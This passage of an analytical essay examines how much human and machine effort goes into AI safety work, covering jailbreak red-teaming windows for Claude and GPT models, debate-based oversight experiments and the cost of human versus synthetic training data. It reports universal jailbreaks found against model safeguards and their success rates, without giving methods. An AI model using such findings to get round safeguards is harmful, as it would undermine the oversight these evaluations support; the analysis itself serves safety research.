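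According to the list, AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for 8 days, starting on 13 November 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red teaming. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, AISI had three working days and CAISI had one week.

Testing fell from eight days to three, or from six working days to three if the eight were calendar days and included a weekend. We can't calculate the hours of work from these periods without knowing how many people did the testing. Three working days come to 24 hours for one full-time tester and 240 for ten. If AISI put one full-time tester on Opus 4.5 and ten on Opus 4.6, the later model got five times as many hours of testing in half as many working days. That is an extreme case, but it is consistent with the published periods.

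CAISI had access to Opus 4.5 for a week, but red teaming may have taken up less than half of that time. Testers also need time to set up their tools, and a company may replace the model or change its safeguards halfway through. As miclchen also notes, access seven days before launch doesn't mean seven days of evaluation.

The length of access still matters, because extra staff can't always make up for too little time. According to the list, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before launch. It decided against a formal assessment because the experiments would have taken too long to develop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

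### 700,000 machine hours and an unknown number of human ones

When red teaming is automated, the unit of effort changes from human hours to computing time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. A GPU hour is one hour on one graphics processor, here converted to a standard model of chip. The total is equivalent to running nearly a thousand of these processors nonstop for a month.

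OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities: it completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards working, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI had fixed the problem it found, but this test doesn't measure how many others remained.

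OpenAI is much less precise about human effort. Its account of outside testing states that four private organisations had access from 3 June 2026, for more than a month, and used both human experts and automated methods, but it doesn't give the number of people or their hours. That description would fit a total of 160 hours, if each organisation had one person working one day a week for five weeks, or 4,000 hours, if each had five people working full time over the same period.

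AISI also tested GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. OpenAI reports that these were "often developed within hours". OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

A few hours of expert work can't be fairly compared with 700,000 hours of computing without knowing what information each kind of tester had. AISI could see the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and immediate feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI doesn't say whether its automated search had the same help, or in what order the tests took place. If the search came first, it may have removed many easier weaknesses, which would have made the task harder for AISI's experts.

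An equal-cost comparison would need a price for both kinds of work. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU hour, the automated search cost about $1 million. The same money would buy roughly 2,600 hours from specialists at $400 an hour, the highest rate among the advertised jobs in the section on expertise. The card doesn't report findings per hour for either, so we can't tell whether those specialists would have found more. A good comparison would give people and programs the same target, information and definition of success. It would also count the hours people spent building the automated attacker and checking what it found.

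OpenAI's newer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures effort in attempts for some of its automated tests. The model passes a test of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This is a sensible way to report robustness because small failure rates add up over many attempts. On one family of automated attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 19% of the time, down from 98%. With 1,000 tries, the figure would still be 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a defence that stops one attack often stops similar ones, and a clever attacker learns from failures. These percentages therefore only illustrate why a success rate should be reported with the number of attempts.

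Researchers can also reuse human attacks as test material. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their participants' attacks against an improved set of classifiers, which blocked more of them than the original had. This takes no new red-teaming hours, so the original 4,720 hours can be spread over many tests. But the participants had aimed their attacks at the older system, and people who knew the improved one would have tried something else. Sharma and colleagues caution that the results may not be representative. Cunningham and colleagues likewise conclude that developers still need regular human red teaming, because a system can become very good at passing a fixed set of tests.

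### What the published accounts disclose

The table brings together the human effort behind these tests. A dash means that the source in the first column doesn't give the detail.

| Test and source | Human hours | People | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bounty (Sharma and colleagues) | 4,720, interval 3,241–7,417 | 183 active | Self-rated experience; scored applications | Description of the system; feedback on reports |
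| Production version, 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1,736, no interval | – | – | Direct access; sample questions and scoring guides |
| AISI on GPT-5.5 (Transformer) | 6 to first success | – | "Expert" | – |
| AISI on Claude Opus 4.5 (miclchen) | – | – | – | 8 days |
| AISI on Claude Opus 4.6 (miclchen) | – | – | – | 3 working days |
| Microsoft on GPT-5 (miclchen) | – | Over 70 | "Experts" | Several weeks |
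| Outside testers on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 (miclchen) | – | – | – | "A number of weeks" |
| Four organisations on GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | – | – | Mostly familiar with earlier models | Over a month; inside view of safeguards |
| AISI on GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | "Within hours" for many successes | – | – | Several rounds; inside view of safeguards |

Only the two Constitutional Classifiers papers give total hours, and only the first gives a range. Without a total, Microsoft's 70 experts could have spent one day each on GPT-5, or 560 hours altogether, or three full-time weeks each, or 8,400 hours. No source reports session lengths, although reading harmful replies for hours can tire and distress testers.

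Even a published total of hours needs a definition of success. According to Puresource News, a bug bounty for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, logged over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule for failed searches, that excludes a success rate above about one per 333 hours for people like those in the programme. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said this wasn't a real jailbreak.

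Both sides could be right under their own definitions, since an attack that gets one forbidden answer is much easier to find than a universal one. The launch also changed how much effort went into attacking the model. If 2,000 people each spent half an hour trying to break it on the first day, they put in as many hours as the whole bounty programme.

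## Debate: the judge's time and everyone else's

Unlike red teaming, which becomes more informative as people put more hours into it, debate is meant to let a judge decide well in little time. Papers on debate therefore report efficiency, but they tend to measure it in rounds or words, and only for the judge.

### A score that charges for each round

In the main comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people played every role. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Debaters could quote short passages, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop.

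| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters from debaters or consultant per round | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

The researchers scored each judge with the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the correct answer scores −0.25, while one who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.42.

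A judge who ignores the arguments and says 50% at the start scores log₂(0.5) = −1. The average debate scored higher than this, but the average consultancy didn't, even though judges in consultancies were right 74% of the time.

Consultancy scored low mainly because judges were sometimes very confident in a wrong answer, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily. The length of the consultancies mattered less. Four rounds lower a judge's score by at most 0.20 points, so the average consultancy would have scored about −1.04 even with no penalty for rounds. The difference in rounds explains only about 0.07 of the 0.35 points between debate and consultancy. The score therefore mostly measures accuracy and well-judged confidence, with a small adjustment for the judge's time.

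Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 so that a judge who was 90% sure would benefit from another round if it raised that confidence by two percentage points. Judges still stopped too early. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates came after a single round, before either side could rebut the other. The researchers suggest that judging another round took time and effort that their formula didn't account for. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so the formula presumably left out their effort rather than any lost pay.

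### What "68% of the length" leaves out

According to Michael and colleagues, debates were 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). But the debaters together wrote more per round than a consultant did. Multiplying average rounds by average characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy. The judge therefore had about 89% as much to read in a debate, while writing about a third fewer turns.

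We can't convert either figure into minutes, because the paper doesn't give the time per judgement. Some rounds may also have been more tiring than others. The judges agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding a passage.

Neither figure includes the debaters' time. The average story had 27,700 characters, or roughly 5,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Two people must read the story for a debate, compared with one for a consultancy. Michael and colleagues reduced the reading time per debate by having the same two or three people argue several questions about a story. With almost three debates per story, two readers add about 14 minutes of reading to each debate instead of 40, plus the time they spend writing their arguments.

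Human debaters also made the judge wait. The judge saw neither side's argument until both sides had submitted, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have identified them. Participants could log in whenever they liked, but the researchers set aside hours each week to keep debates moving. In one published transcript, a judge who had overlooked some evidence apologises with the words "not sure where I was mentally last week". A three-round debate could apparently last more than a week, and the judge then had to remember what it was about.

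The debaters' hours count as research labour only if models can argue in their place in real use, and in 2023 that wasn't clear. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, so debate had no advantage. A developer who wanted the 84% accuracy at that time would have had to pay people to argue, and their hours would have been operating labour.

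Michael and colleagues propose training a model to imitate the verdicts of people who judge debates between AI systems, domain experts or both. They add that people would have to keep supplying verdicts as the debaters improve and the topics change. If domain experts argue in some of those debates, their hours also count toward the human time the method requires.

The number of rounds also doesn't account for the judges' practice. Participants saw the correct answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. They had more practice with debate than with consultancy, because data collection began in February 2023 and the researchers only developed the consultancy baseline in June. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between individual judges, debate's advantage remained just statistically significant (p = 0.049). That analysis doesn't allow for practice,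 which could have favoured either method, because judges were newer to consultancy but had more general experience of judging by the time they did it.

### A thousand hours of judging

A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got good results with models as debaters. It used questions about the same kind of story, and its main test used GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Every transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words, so debate's advantage didn't come from giving judges more to read.

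The paper is unusually open about human work. It reports over a thousand hours of judging, and an appendix gives the pay as $35 an hour, which makes at least $35,000. Only a small part of the judgements belonged to the main test:

| Stage | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 953 | 15% |
| Seven earlier experiments to improve the set-up | 2,362 | 36% |
| Everything else, including training, selection and side experiments | 3,161 | 49% |
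| Total | 6,476 | 100% |

If the thousand hours cover all 6,476 judgements, each took about 9 minutes and cost $5.40. If they cover only the main test, each took over an hour, which is hard to believe for 900 words. Dividing the total cost by the 953 judgements in the main test gives about $37 per judgement. A company that adopted the finished method wouldn't have to repeat the experiments that improved it, but it would still have to find and train judges.

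Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, who spent a week on 24 practice questions with feedback and another week on 24 trial questions without it. If everyone finished, they made 1,440 judgements, 50% more than in the main test. The researchers kept 21 people, who then did one to two hours of paid training in stating their confidence accurately.

The researchers selected judges by how often each recruit agreed with the others and how well they explained their answers. They did not use accuracy, because a developer who needs debate may have no answer key to measure it with. When they checked afterwards, ranking the recruits by accuracy would have given much the same order. This suggests that developers could select good judges in real use, at least on tasks where the majority is usually right.

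Khan and colleagues also compared debates that judges only read with debates in which they could comment after each round. Accuracy was the same, but the interactive version took more human time because judges spent time commenting and had to wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round. In pilots with human debaters, however, Michael and colleagues had found that debates without a judge's questions were more confusing and often ended too early. A developer might therefore need to test both versions again when the debaters change.

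### Six judges for one question

Several people judged each question in the main test, so Khan and colleagues could pool their verdicts. The best pooling methods gave more weight to confident judges. With up to six verdicts per question, pooling raised the accuracy of debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. There were 47 questions, so the difference between 95% and 98% is only one or two questions.

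Pooling six verdicts takes six times the judging, which raises the cost per question from $5.40 to about $32 and cuts errors from 12 per hundred questions to between two and five. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error costs. A paper that reported 98% accuracy without mentioning the six judges would make debate look much cheaper than it is.

Debate stayed ahead when the researchers pooled verdicts in both methods. Pooling raised each method's accuracy by as much as 10 points, so consultancy could reach about 88% at most, which is what debate achieves with a single judge. Debate needs perhaps a sixth as much judging as consultancy to reach that accuracy.

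It isn't clear why pooling helps. Each judge read a separately generated transcript, so the pooled verdict averages out the debaters' bad performances as well as the judges' mistakes. Khan and colleagues leave open which matters more. Judges' mistakes can only be remedied with more human time, but if the debaters' performances matter more, better debaters could bring much of the gain with some additional computing. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because in 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

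Asking for more opinions only when the first judge is unsure would take less time. In debates that judges only read, verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were right 94% of the time. If five more people judged only the remaining 35%, the average would be 2.75 judgements per question instead of six. Overall accuracy would probably be lower than with full pooling, since nobody would catch the first judge's confident mistakes.

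### Equal minutes, unequal judges

Debate and consultancy can also take the same time per judgement but use different judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical, for instance about vaccines. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies. Both kinds of session had three rounds and took about 11 minutes on average.

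| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Judges | 68 | 51 |
| Sessions per judge | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Accuracy before the session | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy after the session | 60.0% | 70.1% |

All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for debate, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. An average minute of judging in debate therefore came from a more practised and more carefully chosen judge, which may explain some of the 10 points that debate seems to have gained for no extra time.

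To estimate how much the selection might matter, suppose everyone did the same number of consultancies and the 17 people who dropped out were right half the time. The other 51 would then have been right 63.3% of the time in consultancy, and debate's advantage would shrink from 10.1 points to 6.8. Selection would explain the whole advantage only if the 17 had been right just 30% of the time, which is far worse than guessing, so selection alone is very unlikely to account for the result.

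Accuracy before the session supports the same conclusion, since the debate judges started only 1.8 points higher. But that comparison is weak evidence of how well they questioned an AI system, which is close to what the researchers selected them for.

Rahman and colleagues controlled for some of this with regression models that give each participant a separate baseline, which allows for lasting differences in skill between judges. But they used these models mainly to study the effect of prior beliefs, and the 10-point advantage comes from a plain comparison of the two sets of sessions. No statistical model could remove the effect of practice, because every judge did consultancy before debate. The researchers could have separated the effect of practice from that of debate by having half the judges start with debate.

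The 11 minutes also exclude the search for judges. The researchers surveyed 650 people to find those with suitable beliefs, which cost $1,973. At about 9.5 minutes each, the surveys took around 100 hours, compared with about 164 for the 896 sessions. The true session total is somewhat higher, since the researchers discarded incomplete and suspiciously quick sessions. Most of the survey time is research labour, because a company wouldn't normally need equal numbers of believers and sceptics.

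### What changes when a model judges

Kenton and colleagues used models as judges, so they needed none of this recruiting. They made about 5 million calls to language models, using nine sets of 128 questions each. Human judges would have had to give one verdict on each debate and two on each consultancy, one for each answer the consultant could defend. At 9 minutes per verdict and $35 an hour, that would have taken over 500 hours and cost about $18,000. That covers only one version of the experiment, and the researchers tried four judge models and many variations.

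Human judges also use up questions, because someone who has judged a debate about a story knows too much to judge another about the same story. This left Khan and colleagues with only 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. A model can judge the same question any number of times because it doesn't remember earlier debates.

Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges, which made it practical to test debate against simpler alternatives. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. They also had the judge answer without any help, which would take a human judge the least time because there is no transcript to read. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate beat unaided answers for all but the weakest judge. On most other tasks, it helped little or not at all. If human judges were similar, reading debates on those tasks would mostly waste their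 time.

The choice of baseline mattered too. Consultancy looks bad partly because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. On questions with a hidden article, models that could choose which answer to defend picked the correct one 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. But judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer in a debate, which is arguably the more important skill in an overseer.

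These results are about model judges, and people may behave differently. With debate, Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time, while GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time on the same questions. The people tended to be underconfident and the model overconfident. Interaction made model judges less accurate in a larger test, but it made no difference to human judges.

A model can be as accurate as human judges and still be a poor substitute for them in such an experiment. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did, but it agreed with the human judge in only 67.9% of cases, when chance would give 50%. The researchers then told the model to imitate individual participants, including their beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to 78.5%, well above that of the people it was imitating, but its agreement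 with them did not rise.

A developer who plans to use model judges can learn a lot from such experiments. If the judges will be people, the experiments can narrow down which versions of debate are worth testing, but they can't measure how long a person would need or how well that person would judge. Kenton and colleagues name the lack of human judges as a limitation and say it is uncertain whether people could follow the arguments of AI systems far more capable than themselves.

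### What the four papers disclose

None of the three experiments with human judges measured fatigue, although inattention was a common problem. Judges missed a clear argument in 38% of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed, and misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25% of the mistaken verdicts in Khan and colleagues' test. Some of these judges may have been tired, but we can't tell without session lengths. Khan and colleagues spread the main test over four weeks, and at 9 minutes per question each judge had only about seven hours of work. That is a light load if done a little every day, but the judges could also have done it all in one sitting.

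A dash in the table means that the paper doesn't give the detail.

| Study | Judges' hours | Skill and training | Selection | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | – | 12 student debaters with at least a year's experience, 6 researchers, 1 master's student; regular feedback | Recruited from a university debate team and the research team | – |
| Khan and colleagues | Over 1,000 at $35; no time per judgement | Fluent English and good reasoning; two weeks of practice and trials; 1–2 hours of confidence training | 21 of 30, by agreement and quality of explanations | – |
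| Rahman and colleagues | About 11 minutes per session, or roughly 164 hours | Members of the public; all had done consultancy before debate | 68 of 650, by beliefs and quality of responses; then 51 of 68, by performance | – |
| Kenton and colleagues | None | Four language models of different strength | Chosen to be weaker than the debaters, or equal to them | Not applicable |

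## Does leaving out the cost change which method looks better?

Debate papers leave out much of the human work behind their results, and so do papers on RLHF, safe reinforcement learning and red teaming. The argument that these gaps mislead people who are choosing a method has four premises:

1. Competing methods need different amounts of human work.
2. Which method scores higher can depend on how much human work each one gets.
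3. Published comparisons usually neither give the methods equal amounts of human work nor disclose how much each one used.
4. The undisclosed differences are large enough to reverse real rankings.

Premises 1 to 3 show only that a published ranking could be wrong. Premise 4 turns this into a claim about actual rankings, and it has the weakest support.

### How good is the evidence for each premise?

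Methods clearly need different amounts of human work. An AI label costs about a hundredth as much as a human one. People controlled a robot for over half of its steps under one system and for less than 1% under another. Watching for a danger that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as long.

There is also good evidence that rankings can depend on the budget. Mallen and Belrose found that the best mix of cheap and expensive labels changes as the budget grows, though they invented the prices. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small open models on two tasks, helpful chat and summarising Reddit posts, using either real human preferences or machine-made ones. A model judge then compared each trained model's answers with reference answers. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. The table shows the effect of human summary data on one of the models,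 Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Human examples | Estimated cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |

Training this model on $3,900 worth of human data makes it worse, but training it on $13,000 worth makes it clearly better. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data.

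There is good evidence that published comparisons tend not to report how much human work each method took, since even an audit of 1,603 language-processing papers had no category for time. It is less clear how often researchers equalise that work. Xu and colleagues did, by giving both of their systems the same Blocker. Others equalise the wrong thing. Banerjee and colleagues point out that *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an earlier comparison of human and AI feedback, used the same number of examples from each source, so the costs were very different. Nobody seems to have counted how many comparisons of safety methods fall into each group.

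The premise that the differences reverse real rankings is the hardest to support, because a large difference in hours isn't enough to reverse one. The method that used fewer hours must also improve enough when it gets more, or the other must get enough worse when it gets fewer. Few papers measure either. The most direct evidence would be a re-analysis of published comparisons of safety methods that counts the human effort and ranks the methods again. We know of no such re-analysis, although there may be one. The study by Banerjee and colleagues comes closest, but it compares two sources of training data rather than, say, debate and RLHF.

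### Three ways a comparison can mislead

At worst, leaving out cost can make the wrong method look better. On the helpfulness task, 10,000 human examples gave two of the three models a higher win rate than any amount of synthetic (machine-made) data that Banerjee and colleagues tried. A paper that used 10,000 examples of each kind would therefore rank human data first for those two models, even though the human examples would cost $13,000 and the synthetic ones about $100. At equal budgets of up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data every time. A team with $1,000 to spend would therefore pick the wrong source if it relied on a comparison that used equal numbers of examples.

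This reversal comes from real training runs, but its size depends on the assumed price of $1.30 per human example. It also disappears for a team with $13,000, because that team could afford all the human data.

A comparison can also rank two methods correctly but exaggerate the difference between them. Hakimi and colleagues' model labels seemed to cost a tenth as much as human labels, but they cost about two thirds as much once both totals include the human-labelled test set. Model labelling is still cheaper, but a team worried about the model's biases might pay the difference for human labels, which it would be unlikely to consider at ten times the price.

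Finally, a ranking may hold only for rich laboratories. With $13,000 of human summary data, Qwen rises from 41% to 52%. A group that spends only $1,000 ends up at 28%, worse than if it had done nothing. Most research groups could find $13,000, but other kinds of judgement cost more. Suppose that each example took a lawyer 15 minutes at the $400 an hour that PYMNTS reports, or $100 per example. If the curve had the same shape, a group would have to spend about $600,000 to get back to where the untrained model started. A laboratory that could pay for 10,000 examples might truthfully report that the method works, but most readers couldn't afford to reproduce the benefit.

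### A break-even test

Readers often don't need to know the missing cost. They can ask how large it would have to be to reverse the result, and then judge whether that is plausible. When two methods reach the same score,

break-even cost = reported cost of the expensive method − reported cost of the cheap one

The ranking reverses if the unreported cost of the cheap method exceeds that of the expensive one by more than this amount.

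On the helpfulness task, for the two models where human data eventually did better, synthetic data came close to its best result for about $400. Human data caught up somewhere between $1,000 and $13,000, and Banerjee and colleagues tested no budgets in between. Subtracting the $400 gives a break-even cost between $600 and $12,600.

Both reported costs leave out staff time. For the synthetic data, someone had to write prompts for invented users, strip out the generator's chatty openings and filter out near-duplicate conversations. At an assumed $100 an hour, the break-even point is between 6 and 126 hours of this work. Six hours seems too little for a pipeline like this, and 126 hours, or about three weeks, seems high but not absurd. Human data also takes staff time, for recruitment and instructions, so only the difference between the two matters. Synthetic data may well be cheaper here, but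 a team that needs a single dataset can't be sure from the published figures. A team that reuses the pipeline for ten datasets can divide the setup cost by ten, and should be much more confident that synthetic data is cheaper.

The same approach works when a price is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues varied their price for human data from $1.00 to $1.60 per example, and their conclusions held. If an example cost only 10 cents, 10,000 of them would cost $1,000, and human data would give better results at equal cost for two models. The break-even price could be somewhat higher if fewer examples were enough. But the human examples average about 1,050 tokens, or roughly 800 words. At $10 an hour and 250 words a minute, reading alone would cost about 53 cents per example, so the price probably isn't low enough to reverse the result.

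On summarising, synthetic data ranks above human data even if a large unreported cost is added. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 72% with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data, but only 59% with $13,000 of human data. If the synthetic data also took 120 hours of unreported work at $100 an hour, that would add $12,000 and still leave it ahead. The break-even cost must be higher than that, because human data was still behind at $13,000. If human data never catches up, no unreported cost can reverse the result.

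The way the judge graded the summaries is a bigger worry for this result than the missing cost. The judge had instructions to mark a summary as the loser if it repeated itself or was longer than the post. Models trained on human summaries averaged 213 tokens per summary, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic summaries, so the instructions may have favoured synthetic data. Two of the researchers also graded 50 pairs of summaries by hand and agreed with each other on only 60%.

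Many papers report different scores for the two methods, with no common target. In that case the reader needs to know how much the losing method gains each time its human work doubles:

break-even ratio = 2^(lead of the winning method / gain per doubling)

Suppose one method leads another by five points, and the trailing method gains one point each time its human work doubles. Giving both methods the same amount of human work would close the gap only if the leader had used at least 32 times as much. At two points per doubling, a ratio of 5.7 is enough. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model gained about 1.1% per doubling of its human comparisons, so a five-point lead between two such models would be fairly safe unless the leader had used at least 20 times as many comparisons. This assumes that the gain per doubling stays constant, and Qwen's results with human summaries show that this assumption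 can be badly wrong.

Debate also keeps its lead in Khan and colleagues' main test when judging time is counted. Consultancy needed the pooled judgments of about six judges to match a single debate judge, and a debate is unlikely to take six times as long to judge as a consultancy of the same length.

### Isn't human labour small beside computing?

The objection is that AI developers spend so much on computing that the cost of human judgement barely affects the total. If one method needs $50,000 more labelling and another needs $5 million more computing, the computing determines which method costs less.

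No audited account covers the whole industry, so the evidence comes from several kinds of source with different strengths. Zhu and Kang's blog post, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, collects revenue estimates for labelling companies and public estimates of training costs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, broke down spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they went public. Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blogger's reading of the prospectus for Z.ai (which the blog calls by its other name, Zhipu), gives a separate figure for annotation. The OpenAI figures come only from press reports of internal forecasts. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives $500 million for acquiring training data, and The Decoder gives $32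 billion for training models.

| Source | What it compares | Human data as a share of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Labelling companies' revenue and the final training runs of leading models, 2024 | 310% |
| Epoch AI on MiniMax | All spending except computing and staff, and R&D computing, first nine months of 2025 | At most about 61% |
| Epoch AI on Z.ai | The same, first half of 2025 | At most about 26% |
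| Nuefunnel on Z.ai | Annotation and computing within R&D costs | About 10% |
| PC Gamer and The Decoder on OpenAI | Buying training data and training models, 2026 forecasts | About 1.6% |

The percentages for MiniMax and Z.ai in Epoch AI's rows are upper limits on labelling bought from outside, because the remaining spending also includes things like rent and marketing. Any labelling by the companies' own staff would be an additional cost. OpenAI's $500 million may cover licences for existing text as well as human judgement.

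Most of the gap between 310% and 10% comes from what counts as computing. Zhu and Kang include only the final training run of each released model, but developers spend far more on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. If that share were typical, the 310% would become about 31% of R&D computing.

One of their examples shows the same effect. They estimate that having people label the 140,000 training examples for the model MiniMax-M1 would have cost $14 million, assuming $100 per example. That is 28 times the $500,000 spent on computing for the training run, but only about a tenth of the $142 million MiniMax spent on R&D computing in nine months.

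Revenue is also an imperfect measure of human work. The recruitment company Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from model developers, and pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. That suggests contractors received roughly $370 million for work on those developers' models. willdepue, who wants laboratories to spend far more on data, estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that all vendors together receive about $7 billion a year. OpenAI forecasts spending more than four times that amount on training alone.

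*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) puts the value of training data at ten or more times the cost of training for every model it studied. That figure isn't a cost of oversight, because it estimates what the writers of the training text would have earned if someone had paid them for it, and hardly anyone did.

The objection is therefore right about the total spending of the largest developers. If such a company compares two methods only on cost, the price of computing will often determine which is cheaper, and a fair comparison should include it.

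But most comparisons of safety methods are much smaller. All of Banerjee and colleagues' experiments used about 9,650 GPU hours, which comes to $14,500 at an assumed rate of $1.50 an hour, probably too high for the older processors they used. Commissioning one of their human datasets at the largest size would cost $13,000. For a university group, the human work can easily be half the budget.

Besides money, the supply of trained people can limit which methods a company can use. A company can rent more processors the same day, but new psychiatrists would first have to train for its task. If two methods cost the same but one needs 2,000 hours of work that only 20 people can do, the company may be unable to use that method at all.

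### Other objections

A critic might say that the hours spent on a paper are a poor guide to the hours a method needs in use. Only 15% of the judgements in Khan and colleagues' debate study belonged to the main test. If we counted all of them towards the human time debate needs, a careful study would make the method look more demanding than a sloppier one would.

This is a good reason to keep research labour and operating labour separate, but readers can't do that when a paper reports neither. Research labour can also distort the scores. Suppose a team spends 300 hours improving the instructions for its own method and leaves the baseline unchanged. Adopters don't have to repeat that work, but part of the method's lead in the paper comes from it. The same effort might have improved the baseline just as much.

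AI feedback may make the human cost negligible. AI labels already cost about a cent, and the models that produce them keep improving. Banerjee and colleagues generated their synthetic data with a small, old model, and that data still matched or beat human data at every shared budget. If every method can use nearly free AI judges, all methods will tie on human cost.

That may well happen for tasks that models judge reliably. But a bigger budget doesn't remove all the limits of cheap labels. Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data stopped helping well before spending reached $1,000, and for one model the helpfulness win rate fell from 88% to 79% at the largest budget. To notice this, a developer needs a trustworthy test, which people have to build or at least check.

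Spending doesn't yet suggest that human judgement is disappearing. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, according to 茄子, even though AI labels were already very cheap. But PC Gamer reports that OpenAI expects to spend less on acquiring data, and some researchers think that simulated software environments, where models learn by completing tasks, will replace part of the human feedback. If people end up judging only the difficult items, counting labels will become even more misleading.

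Another objection is that a crowdworker's hour and a civil rights attorney's hour are too different to add together, and that a total combining them could mislead readers more than giving no total.

Researchers already convert such hours into money when they need to. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models with human experts by the expected cost of a correct answer. For each set of problems, it estimates which qualifications a person would need, what that person earns and how long a typical problem takes. It uses the dataset's records where they exist, and otherwise relies on similar studies, tutoring rates or the time limits of competitions. Some of these substitutes are crude; a time limit, for example, isn't the average time people take.

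Comparing the cost of two methods often doesn't require converting hours into money. If method A needs 50 hours from crowdworkers and 5 from lawyers, while method B needs 80 and 12, A is cheaper at any wages. If A needed fewer crowdworker hours but more lawyer hours, the cheaper method would depend on the ratio of the two wages. The answer would be unclear only if the actual wage ratio were close to the one at which both methods cost the same.

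Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that random variation in the results is much larger than the distortion from leaving out human effort. Many comparisons of safety methods rest on a few runs or a few dozen judges. In Michael and colleagues' study, for example, debate's lead was barely statistically significant. Correcting such a ranking for human effort makes little sense when the ranking itself may be due to chance.

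In many existing papers, the data are compatible with no difference between the two methods, so there is no ranking to reverse and the break-even test should stop there. But more runs will reduce the noise without removing the distortion from uncounted human work. Suppose method B scores two points higher only because it received more labels, and single runs of either method vary with a standard deviation of three points. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the lead could easily be noise. With 50 runs each, it falls to 0.6 points, and researchers are more likely to mistake the effect of the extra labels for a better method.

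Noise can also be small. Banerjee and colleagues trained every model twice on different samples of the data, and the data sources ranked in the same order both times. But comparing two runs can't reveal an error they share, such as a bias in the model that judged the answers.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

The disputed premise is that real rankings reverse when methods get equal human work. Researchers could test this for debate by measuring each method's accuracy at several amounts of human time.

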